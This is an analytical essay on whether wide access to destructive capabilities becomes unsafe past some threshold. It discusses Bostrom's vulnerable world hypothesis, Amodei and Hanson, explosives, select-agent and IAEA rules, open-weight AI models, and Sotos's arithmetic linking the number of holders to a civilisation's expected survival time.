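# Whether Wide Access to Dangerous Capabilities Becomes Unsafe Above Some Level of Destructive Power

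## What the question asks

The debate over wide access to dangerous capabilities concerns how many independent people, companies and states should be able to use something that can cause serious harm. Nearly every household owns a kitchen knife, and in many countries private citizens keep hunting rifles. People commit murder with both, yet societies tolerate millions of ordinary people owning them. People disagree about whether wide ownership stops being safe once a single owner could kill millions of people or end civilisation, and, if so, at what level of destructive power.

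The argument is older than artificial intelligence. Müller (2006) writes in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* that the problem first became urgent after the invention of the atomic bomb, and that prominent physicists disagreed about it. Edward Teller held that ignorance is never preferable to knowledge, however terrible. Robert Oppenheimer wanted to limit the spread of information about nuclear weapons as much as possible. The same dispute later arose over research on dangerous pathogens and, more recently, over AI models that anyone can download.

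### The basic terms

The *destructive capacity* of a capability is the largest harm that one holder could cause in one use of it, allowing for existing defences. Someone with a kitchen knife might kill a few people before others intervened. A driver who steers into a crowd might kill dozens, and a nuclear weapon over a large city could kill hundreds of thousands. Because the measure allows for defences, the same virus has a lower destructive capacity in a vaccinated population than in an unvaccinated one. The measure does not include how often anyone would want to cause such harm.

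A *holder* is a person, group, company or state that can use the capability without anyone else's permission. A farmer who keeps a rifle at home is a holder. A missile crew member who needs a code from higher command to launch is not a holder, but the state that issues the code is.

*Dispersal* is an increase in the number of independent holders of a capability. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls one form of it "technique propagation", which Müller illustrates with telephones. A few specialists who know how to cheat coin-operated phone booths are a minor nuisance, but a downloadable program that gives every mobile phone user free calls is a significant problem. Each free call costs the phone company about as much as before, but far more people make them. *Concentration* means keeping a capability with a few holders who can deny it to others, as when a hospital locks up its morphine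 and gives the keys to a handful of staff.

A *threshold* is a level of destructive capacity above which, some people claim, wide access is unsafe, other things equal. That qualification is needed because usefulness also matters. Cars can be fairly destructive by everyday standards, but most countries license nearly any competent adult to drive one because so much of ordinary life depends on driving.

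### How societies already grade access

Laws already tend to restrict more destructive items more tightly. An adult can buy a kitchen knife in a supermarket, but many countries require a licence or a background check for a firearm. The rules for items more destructive than firearms are stricter and more exact, and they differ in what they control.

Explosives law shows the grading clearly because legislators set it out in numbers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make explosives. It sets a limit value for each restricted substance, a concentration above which members of the general public may not buy, possess or use it. A member state can license individuals to exceed that limit, but only for certain substances and only up to a second, higher concentration. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives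 precursors* (2019) explains that authorities deciding on an application must consider whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker mixture would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Businesses can still buy restricted substances, but the seller must ask for identification, the nature of the trade and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months.

The European Union also explained its upper limit. Above that concentration, it said, the risk that someone will make explosives outweighs the legitimate private use, which is negligible because weaker mixtures or other substances achieve the same effect. So the legislators considered how useful the chemical was as well as how much damage it could do. If hobbyists had an important use for the concentrated form, the same danger might have led to a different limit.

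American law screens each person who wants access to a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins on a federal list. Under the federal rule, published online in the eCFR as *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, nobody may have access until the Attorney General has carried out a security risk assessment and a federal health or agriculture official has approved the applicant. The approval lasts at most three years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes the assessment as an FBI records check for anything that would legally bar the applicant. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so a person with a key to the freezer would need approval even if they never opened it.

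The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) records that the US government designated some agents on the list as "Tier 1" because they combine the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the greatest potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess staff before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards.

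Fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, comes under a different sort of rule because its holders are mostly states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive device. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the figure counts only the isotope uranium-235, and it is 25 kilograms if the uranium is highly enriched, meaning at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kilograms if it is less enriched. The IAEA uses these amounts to decide how closely to inspect, not as permitted allowances. Inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity from a facility over an accounting period.

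These rules show that governments draw lines, but experts disagree about where some of them belong, including the one for plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so any change to the figure becomes a political matter among its member states. The expense of extra inspections is part of what keeps the figure where it is. The two bodies differ this much over how much plutonium is cause for concern, even though it is about as well understood as any dangerous material.

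### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about dangerous capabilities usually involve three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Is there a level of destructive power above which wide access becomes unsafe? Can anyone identify that level before a disaster reveals it? And what should governments, companies or scientists do about capabilities above it?

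Someone can be sure that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. Müller imagines a person who discovers a way to kill all life on Earth at once. He argues that using this discovery would be wrong whatever the purpose, and that spreading it would therefore be wrong too, unless there is some further reason to do so. Most people will probably agree, but this case only fixes a point at the extreme end of the scale. It gives little help with a capability that might kill ten thousand people and also has some medical use. Even the vocabulary for the middle of the scale is unsettled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population, while some recent AI laws define catastrophic harm by death tolls many orders of magnitude smaller.

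Conversely, danger may rise smoothly with destructive capacity, without any natural break. A legislature might still want a numerical limit, just as traffic authorities set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour although nothing special happens at 51. Such a limit can be useful even if its exact value is somewhat arbitrary.

Crossing a line need not lead to a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how some AI companies use "capability thresholds", limits stated as something that a model can do. A company whose model exceeds such a limit may still go ahead if it has put adequate extra safety measures in place. The American pathogen rule similarly requires scientists to be vetted but lets the research continue. Müller, though alarmed by dangerous information, does not want to erase it. He wants a few specialists to know as much as possible about poisons and bombs, because nobody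 can be sure that such things will never be used, and he wants someone to control those specialists. A person who has shown that a capability is too dangerous for everyone to have must therefore still justify the particular restriction they favour and their choice of whom to trust with an exemption.

### Why mistakes in either direction may be permanent

The question would be less pressing if societies could try one arrangement and switch to another when it went badly. They sometimes can with physical objects. A government can buy back rifles, or end retail sales of a chemical and wait for private stocks to run down.

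Published knowledge is much harder to withdraw. Müller explains that digital copies are identical to the original and unlimited in number, and that people can make and send them cheaply and quickly, with little chance of being traced. In one of his examples, from 2002, the German national railway operator, Die Bahn, tried to stop two magazine articles about sabotaging train lines from spreading online. Google, AltaVista and Yahoo removed their links when the company's lawyers asked. Dutch internet providers refused to do the same, so the company took them to court and won. Measures like these make a text harder to find, but they don't remove the copies people have already saved.

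Publishing dangerous information creates new holders of a capability only to the extent that a lack of knowledge was what stopped people from having it, and this varies a great deal from one technology to another. Müller attributes the low level of nuclear proliferation to the difficulty of getting high-tech equipment and raw materials, not to a lack of information.

AI models are an unusual case because the thing people copy is itself a working tool. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall those weights once they are released. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most developers who publish weights do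 not publish the training code or the data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the availability of the weights as the deciding test of whether a model is open, whatever else the developer shares.

When a company runs a closed model on its own servers, it can refuse a user's requests, monitor them or close the account. As long as those controls work, the company is the holder. Once it publishes the weights, everyone with suitable hardware is a holder too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle to many casual users with bad intentions, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody else has stored. Users can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and a developer who later finds a flaw cannot make them install the fix. A developer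 who misjudges an open-weight model's destructive capacity therefore cannot take the model back, although publishing the weights does not in itself imply that this capacity is high.

A closed model can also spread against its developer's wishes, since a thief who steals its weights could copy them like any other file. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind up to December 2025, but it says current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

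Concentration may also become permanent because whoever can deny a capability to everyone else may be able to use it to stay in that position. Grey and Segerie expect the concentration of power through AI to be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". They argue that companies with more data build better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. They also fear that governments with near-perfect surveillance and automated enforcement could shut down the kind of social movements that have changed entrenched systems in the past, such as those to abolish slavery and win votes for women.

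This is a forecast, and it is less certain than the fact that nobody can recall a downloaded file. Some evidence points the other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and the gap had narrowed since the previous edition, so the lead does not look permanent. But the gap is small partly because some well-funded companies release their weights, and they could stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release the weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers withhold them.

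### The main positions

Four positions recur in the debate, and a person can hold more than one. Some people believe that a threshold exists because, among enough holders of a sufficiently destructive capability, at least one will use it, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "vulnerable world". Others hold that wide possession protects people, since a widely armed population can deter attackers and resist a tyrant. Others think safety depends on defence, so that even a very powerful capability can safely spread where preventing harm is easy enough compared with causing it. And some hold that restriction has a catastrophic risk of its own, because the few who keep the capability, or who police everyone else to keep them from getting it, may abuse that power in ways that nobody can later correct.

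## The case for a threshold: one willing user is enough

Bostrom gives the best-known argument that a threshold exists in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn a black ball yet to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

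### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Bostrom uses the history of nuclear weapons to show how much depended on luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the energy of the atom had instead been easy to release, using a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement.

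Szilard would want to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he convinced President Roosevelt, and the government closed the university physics departments. The students and professors who lost their places would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. One of them might publish the answer because he thought the ban was wrong, or let it slip to impress a colleague. Physicists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. Seizing the ingredients would not work either, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

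Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under strict surveillance, and anyone who keeps the forbidden materials can be executed on the spot. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

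The people in this story are no worse than the people of the real 1930s. The only difference is how many of them can build a bomb. Bostrom writes that in the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The expense came from the process of making the bomb rather than from the energy, and nobody in 1933 could have ruled out a cheaper process.

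### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from this story. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

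- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Many states try to prevent murder, for example, but murders still happen.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when they believe their vital security interests are at stake.
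- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few actors, the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis therefore allows that a world that changed these features enough might survive the same technology. Bostrom discusses far stronger policing and global governance as ways to make those changes.

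Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts for over a decade. In a population of about 8 billion, that would be about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic loss would also be far outside experience. Even the Great Depression cut world output by no more than about 15 per cent, on the estimate he cites, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

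Bostrom set the bar below human extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how societies govern themselves. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would accept a lot more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. But his bar is still much higher than a legislature would need. A capability used to kill ten million people every few years would never reach it, yet few people would call wide access to that capability safe.

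Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Why the threshold depends on ease as well as damage

Bostrom calls the danger that comes from wide access a *Type-1 vulnerability*. It arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Some of the other dangers he describes have little to do with wide access. A few powerful states might have strong reasons to launch a nuclear attack before their rivals do, or billions of people might each do a little damage, as they do by emitting greenhouse gases.

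Bostrom argues that the more destructive a single incident would be, the less easy it needs to be to cause one for civilisation to be vulnerable. He illustrates this with variations on his bomb story. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and civilisation is definitely vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a whole year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Bostrom thinks this might not quite count as a civilisational vulnerability, because although a well-resourced terrorist group would be much more dangerous than before, the great majority of cities might escape.

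Bostrom then keeps the effort the same and changes only the damage. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a semi-skilled team of five again works for a year, but produces a biological agent that can kill billions of people when released at a single point. He does find a Type-1 vulnerability here. Only one group has to succeed, so civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

The same effort leads to opposite verdicts because the two weapons require very different numbers of willing people to cause 1.2 billion deaths. If each small bomb killed roughly 100,000 people, it would take 12,000 bombs. With each five-person team building one, 60,000 people would have to be willing to spend a year on mass murder, compared with five people for the biological agent.

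Bostrom's threshold therefore varies with ease of use and is not a single number of deaths. The easier a capability is to use, the less damage one use has to do before wide access becomes unsafe. For a given level of difficulty, there is still a particular destructive capacity above which wide access is unsafe. But if someone finds an easier way to do the same thing, the capability can cross the threshold without becoming more destructive.

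### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls technologies at the worst corner of this graph *recipes for ruin*. These are simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that are almost impossible to govern, and that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage. He thinks many disagreements about technology come down to whether people will one day find such recipes. The "Friendly World Hypothesis" is his name for the view that they almost certainly won't, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and now doubts it. He also sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses.

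Nobody has produced a recipe for ruin, but a civilisation could be vulnerable to one for a very long time without any warning in its own history. Nielsen illustrates this with an imagined planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and much of its surface is covered in grains of magnesium with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, so they could dismiss the danger for the same reason people dismiss recipes for ruin, and they would be wrong. Once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire with a little oxygen and an intense spark. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could sustain itself as it spread across the sands. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, so this is an illustration and not a result.

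The same spark would be harmless in most places on Earth. Nielsen once thought that whether recipes for ruin exist depended only on the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology, but he came to think that accidents of history and environment matter too. For instance, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already cope with it.

### The willing few

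Bostrom's argument also depends on there being people who would use such a technology. He assumes that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city if it were easy. The motive could be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Even if the chance per person is tiny, a large enough population will include some people who would do it.

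In the "easy nukes" story, it might take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation, but each would only have to destroy one city, for their own reasons. They would not need to coordinate or even want civilisation to end.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000. He gives no data for this figure, and the true number might be much smaller. He also concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack maliciously. Willingness probably falls as an act becomes more destructive. But the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe also falls, to a single small team in the "bio-doom" story.

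Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers, a group he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely.

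Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause devastation is between 1 and 10,000, a range of four tenfold steps, and that 10,000 people are willing to attack. Cutting them to 5,000 prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 are needed. On Bostrom's assumption, the chance of this is log₁₀(2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

The risk is easier to reduce while only a few people have the capability. If a new technique at first needs specialised equipment and training, the people who can use it may all be scientists in one kind of laboratory, and screening applicants more closely could make a real difference. American security checks for people who work with dangerous pathogens rely on the same idea. Once an average person can use the technique, there is no longer a small group to screen.

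### Why ability and motive have rarely met

The people who can do great damage are not a random sample of the population, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, saw this as a protection that was about to disappear. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction tended to require rare materials, protected information or large-scale activities. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Their products could also copy themselves. An engineered organism can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, so one person could do far more damage than they could with only what they built by hand.

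Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years. Joy wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

Joy's belief in 2000 that such abuses were already widely within the reach of individuals now looks premature. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, admires Joy's essay but writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise. He argues that AI could remove this barrier.

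Amodei argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague is probably a resourceful scientist with a doctorate, a stable and disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, and is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. A disturbed loner may want to, but probably lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei thinks exceptions are rare, such as Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks.

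There is evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, but Amodei argues that studying successful attackers reveals little about how ability and motive are related in the whole population. If an attack takes a lot of skill, nearly everyone who succeeds will be skilled, however rare the motive is among skilled people. He predicts that if skill stopped being necessary, many less capable people with the motive would start to attack, as already happens with crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings.

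He fears that AI will bring about this change. A sufficiently capable model could guide an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help someone repair a computer. The loner would then have the specialist's ability without the specialist's reasons for restraint. In Bostrom's terms, the attack would become easier while its destructiveness stayed the same. More people would have the capability, and the new holders would be more likely to be dangerous than the specialists.

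Amodei reports that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested its models were already perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is the company's estimate of its own products, and a very small chance of success would still be small after doubling or tripling.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though he has rarely heard it, is that the people whom AI would newly enable might not choose a biological attack. Such an attack might infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It would also take months of patience, which most disturbed people may not have.

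Amodei answers that this is a flimsy protection because motives change. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. No new technology explains the shift, and violent people seemed to be copying one another. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, the idea would be in everyone's mind. Amodei adds that committed terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, can be very patient, and that advances in biology may make more selective attacks possible.

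The history of how people copy methods of killing supports both sides to some extent. A method can be available for a long time before many people take it up, so a capability could spread without an immediate attack. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he thinks the risk would be serious across millions of people and a few years, and for a sufficiently destructive weapon the motive "only has to materialize once".

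### The argument step by step

With the ability–motive point included, the case for a threshold runs as follows:

1. In any large population, a few people would carry out an extremely destructive act if they could, and no punishment would deter all of them.
2. The difficulty of such acts has kept most of these people from becoming holders. As a capability becomes easier to use and more widely available, more of them will become holders.
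3. Holders need nobody's permission, and states cannot reliably stop every attempt.
4. Continued technological progress will produce some capability so destructive that, even after allowing for defences, one use of it, or a number of separate uses that becomes likely once access is wide, would devastate civilisation.
5. Therefore, if that capability becomes widely available while states still cannot stop every attempt, the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely.

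The first three premises already hold for kitchen knives, and societies tolerate this because each attack harms few enough people that society carries on. As the harm from each attack grows, a society can survive fewer of them. It could not survive even one attack with something like "bio-doom", so wide access would be unsafe even if almost every holder were peaceful.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because it is about technologies that do not exist yet. Someone who thinks defences will keep up with weapons can accept the other premises and still reject the conclusion. The argument is also much stronger against letting everyone have a weapon that can kill billions in a single use than against wide access to moderately destructive capabilities. For those, whether wide access is safe depends on how many people would use the capability and how often they would succeed.

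### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards such a threshold. Soon after Bostrom's argument first appeared, Hanson (2018) noted in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

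He later added remarks by the writer Kevin Kelly and the researcher Anders Sandberg to the post. Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg had looked at an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

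Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they focus on extreme and unlikely scenarios. Some of these scenarios call for more government and others for less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers in stronger governance as well as new benefits. These are serious points about policy, but they don't settle whether a threshold exists.

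The missing trend is a more direct challenge, and the best reply is that the hypothesis does not predict a trend. Bostrom's claim is about what future discoveries will make possible, and a discovery can change that suddenly. Nielsen gives the example of the American admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and had extensive experience with naval weapons. Leahy said the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". His experience with chemical explosives was a poor guide because the bomb depended on recently discovered physics.

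The fact that no one has stumbled on a recipe for ruin yet is weak evidence that none exists. Nielsen points out that people usually find dangerous weapons by using a better understanding of nature to direct their search, rather than by chance, and this understanding keeps improving.

Sandberg's finding also fits the ability–motive argument quite well. If the most destructive weapons need large teams and scarce skills, small actors will do limited damage as long as those needs remain, and the record will look flat. Amodei fears that AI will supply the skills. It is less clear that AI could replace the equipment and materials, so this part of the reply is stronger for some weapons than for others.

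Hanson's objection still counts against anyone who says that small groups have already been growing steadily more destructive. The reply to it also has a weakness, which Nielsen partly acknowledges when he says that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense. No period of safety, however long, could refute a claim about every technology that people might ever invent. Such a claim can justify looking for dangerous capabilities, but it can't show that any particular one is dangerous enough to restrict. Showing that requires evidence about how much damage the capability could do, how hard it is to use and who would want to use it.

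## How the number of holders and the chance of use set a limit

Numbers make it easier to test the claim that one willing user is enough. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) estimates how long a technical civilisation usually lasts, a figure needed to estimate how many alien civilisations humans might detect. The answer depends on how many holders could end the civilisation and how likely each of them is to do so.

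### From one holder to many

Let E be the number of holders, and let P be the probability that any one of them triggers a civilisation-ending act in a given year. A particular holder gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 − P. If the holders act independently, two of them both get through with probability (1 − P) × (1 − P), and all of them do with probability (1 − P)^E. Civilisation lasts y years only if this happens y times in a row, so its chance of survival is:

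(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the number of years it takes for this chance to fall to one half. When P is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − P is very close to −P, so the median is about ln 2 ÷ (E × P), or 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

E and P affect the median only through their product. Having ten times as many holders shortens the median as much as making each holder ten times as likely to act. If a government doubled the number of people with access, it would have to halve the average chance of misuse to keep the risk the same.

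For a median of 1,000 years, Sotos calculates that E × P must be no more than 7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This standard is lenient, since it allows about a 7 per cent chance of the end within the first century. In another of his examples, 10,000 holders each have a yearly chance of 10⁻⁷. E × P is then 10⁻³ a year, which narrowly fails the standard, and the chance of the end reaches 1 per cent within about ten years.

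The same formula shows how reliable each holder would have to be for a median of 1,000 years:

| Number of holders | Highest yearly chance per holder |
|---|---|
| 9 (as many as there are nuclear-armed states) | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14 million |
| 180,000 | 1 in 260 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 1 in 12 trillion |

Sotos uses 180,000 as a stand-in for the number of people who might one day be able to engineer a civilisation-ending pathogen. That is roughly how many people had five or more genetics papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. If each had a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of using such a pathogen, the median time until someone did would be about 39 years. At 10⁻⁸, it would be about 385 years. Sotos reports a median lifetime of decades to centuries for human civilisation, even with yearly chances that he considers optimistic.

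The count of authors is a rough proxy for the number of holders. Some authors may only have done the statistics or supplied samples, and publishing five papers does not show that someone could make such a weapon. But the count could also be too low for the future, because it leaves out everyone who would become a holder if the work got easier.

It would also be very hard for a government to show that the people it screens meet the standard in the table. Suppose 180,000 people held such a capability for a century, a total of 18 million holder-years, and nobody misused it. By a standard statistical rule, that record would still be compatible with a yearly chance of misuse of about one in 6 million per holder, which is more than 40 times what the standard allows.

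### What the model implies about other planets

The chance of survival halves with every median that passes, so after 80 medians only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would be left. Sotos offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens when there seems to be nothing special about Earth. He notes that it is also compatible with the "Great Filter", Hanson's name for whatever keeps lifeless matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread visibly through space.

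Cooper (2013) had already made a similar argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. He claims that every community that becomes space-faring will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

The silence of space is weak evidence for either account, because life or intelligence might be rare. Cooper's argument also works only if every civilisation fails, since one that survived and spread might be visible. For Sotos's model to eliminate nearly all civilisations, E × P would have to stay high for 80 medians, and a civilisation that found a way to lower it would escape. The case for a threshold on Earth requires only that a very small chance per holder can become a large overall chance when there are enough holders.

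### Why expected harm alone gives no threshold

Sotos assumes that a single act ends civilisation. Most dangerous capabilities would do less damage, so we also need to know how the results of the same arithmetic change as the damage grows.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people hold a capability and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of misusing it in a given year. On average, there will be one attack every ten years. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year if each attack kills 100 people, and 100 million deaths a year if each kills a billion.

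An attack that kills 100 million people is far worse than one that kills 100, but expected deaths rise in proportion to the number of people an attack kills. There is no level of destructive capacity at which the danger suddenly changes in kind.

A legislature could still find a break-even point by comparing harm with benefit. If the same capability saved 1,000 lives a year, it would do more good than harm as long as an average attack killed fewer than 10,000 people. But this point would move whenever the benefit changed. It also wouldn't depend on the number of holders if each new holder added as much benefit as the last. With ten million holders, attacks and lives saved would both increase tenfold, so the break-even point would still be 10,000 deaths per attack. Expected harm by itself therefore doesn't explain why a capability should be safe with a few people and unsafe with many.

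A permanent loss could explain such a threshold. Ten attacks that each kill 100 million people, spread over several centuries, kill as many people as one attack that kills a billion, but people can rebuild between the smaller attacks. If the large attack permanently ended civilisation, the loss would also include everything that later generations would have done, so the harm would jump at that point instead of rising smoothly.

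That point may be very high if the irrecoverable loss is extinction. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a best guess that at least 99.9 per cent of people would have to die, leaving at most 8 million out of 8 billion, before extinction became more likely than not. This is one person's guess, and civilisation might be lost for good at a much lower death toll than extinction would require. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the population was not an estimate of how large a loss people could recover from.

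Even if a society can survive each attack on its own, attacks can come faster than it can repair the damage. Suppose the million holders again produce one attack every ten years on average, and the society can repair the damage from only one attack at a time. If each repair takes three years, the society will sometimes fall behind but will catch up. If each takes fifteen, unrepaired damage will keep piling up.

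On these assumptions, the threshold is the point where the repair time equals the average gap between attacks, which is 1 ÷ (E × P) years. Unlike the break-even point, this threshold depends heavily on the number of holders. With ten million holders, there would be an attack every year, and wide access would become unsafe once the damage from each attack took more than a year to repair. With 100,000, there would be one attack a century, and the same society could cope with far more destructive attacks. Real societies can repair several things at once, which would raise the threshold, but a bad enough attack would also destroy some of the hospitals, factories and expertise needed for repairs, which would lower it.

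### How far the assumptions can be trusted

Sotos's formula assumes that P stays the same from year to year, that holders decide independently and that no attempt fails. All three assumptions are probably false, but not all of them make the result too pessimistic.

If E or P changes over time, the chance of survival depends on the sum of the yearly risks. Suppose E × P starts at 10⁻³, as in Sotos's example of 10,000 holders, and the number of holders doubles every decade while P stays constant. The median survival time falls from almost 700 years to less than 60. But a high risk today doesn't make disaster inevitable if the risk falls quickly enough. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, perhaps because defences keep improving, the yearly risks add up to only about 20 per cent however long civilisation lasts, and the chance of surviving indefinitely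 is about 82 per cent.

The chance of an attack also depends on whether holders act independently, since they may influence one another or respond to the same events. If 1,000 holders each have a one-in-1,000 chance of acting this year and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 63 per cent. If they would all act together or not at all, it is only 0.1 per cent. When a single use would be catastrophic, a given number of attackers is therefore less dangerous bunched into a few years than spread over many. Copycats can still increase the danger, because if one attack gives other people the idea, it raises P itself. For attacks that a society could survive one at a time, a cluster may also be much worse than the same number spread out.

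Many attempts would also fail. If only one in a hundred succeeded, the median time to the first success would be about a hundred times longer at the same rate of attempts. On average there would be 99 failures before the first success, so governments would get many warnings and could restrict access or improve defences. The formula leaves out this learning, which would help most against attacks that are difficult to carry out and would not help if the first attempt succeeded and ended civilisation.

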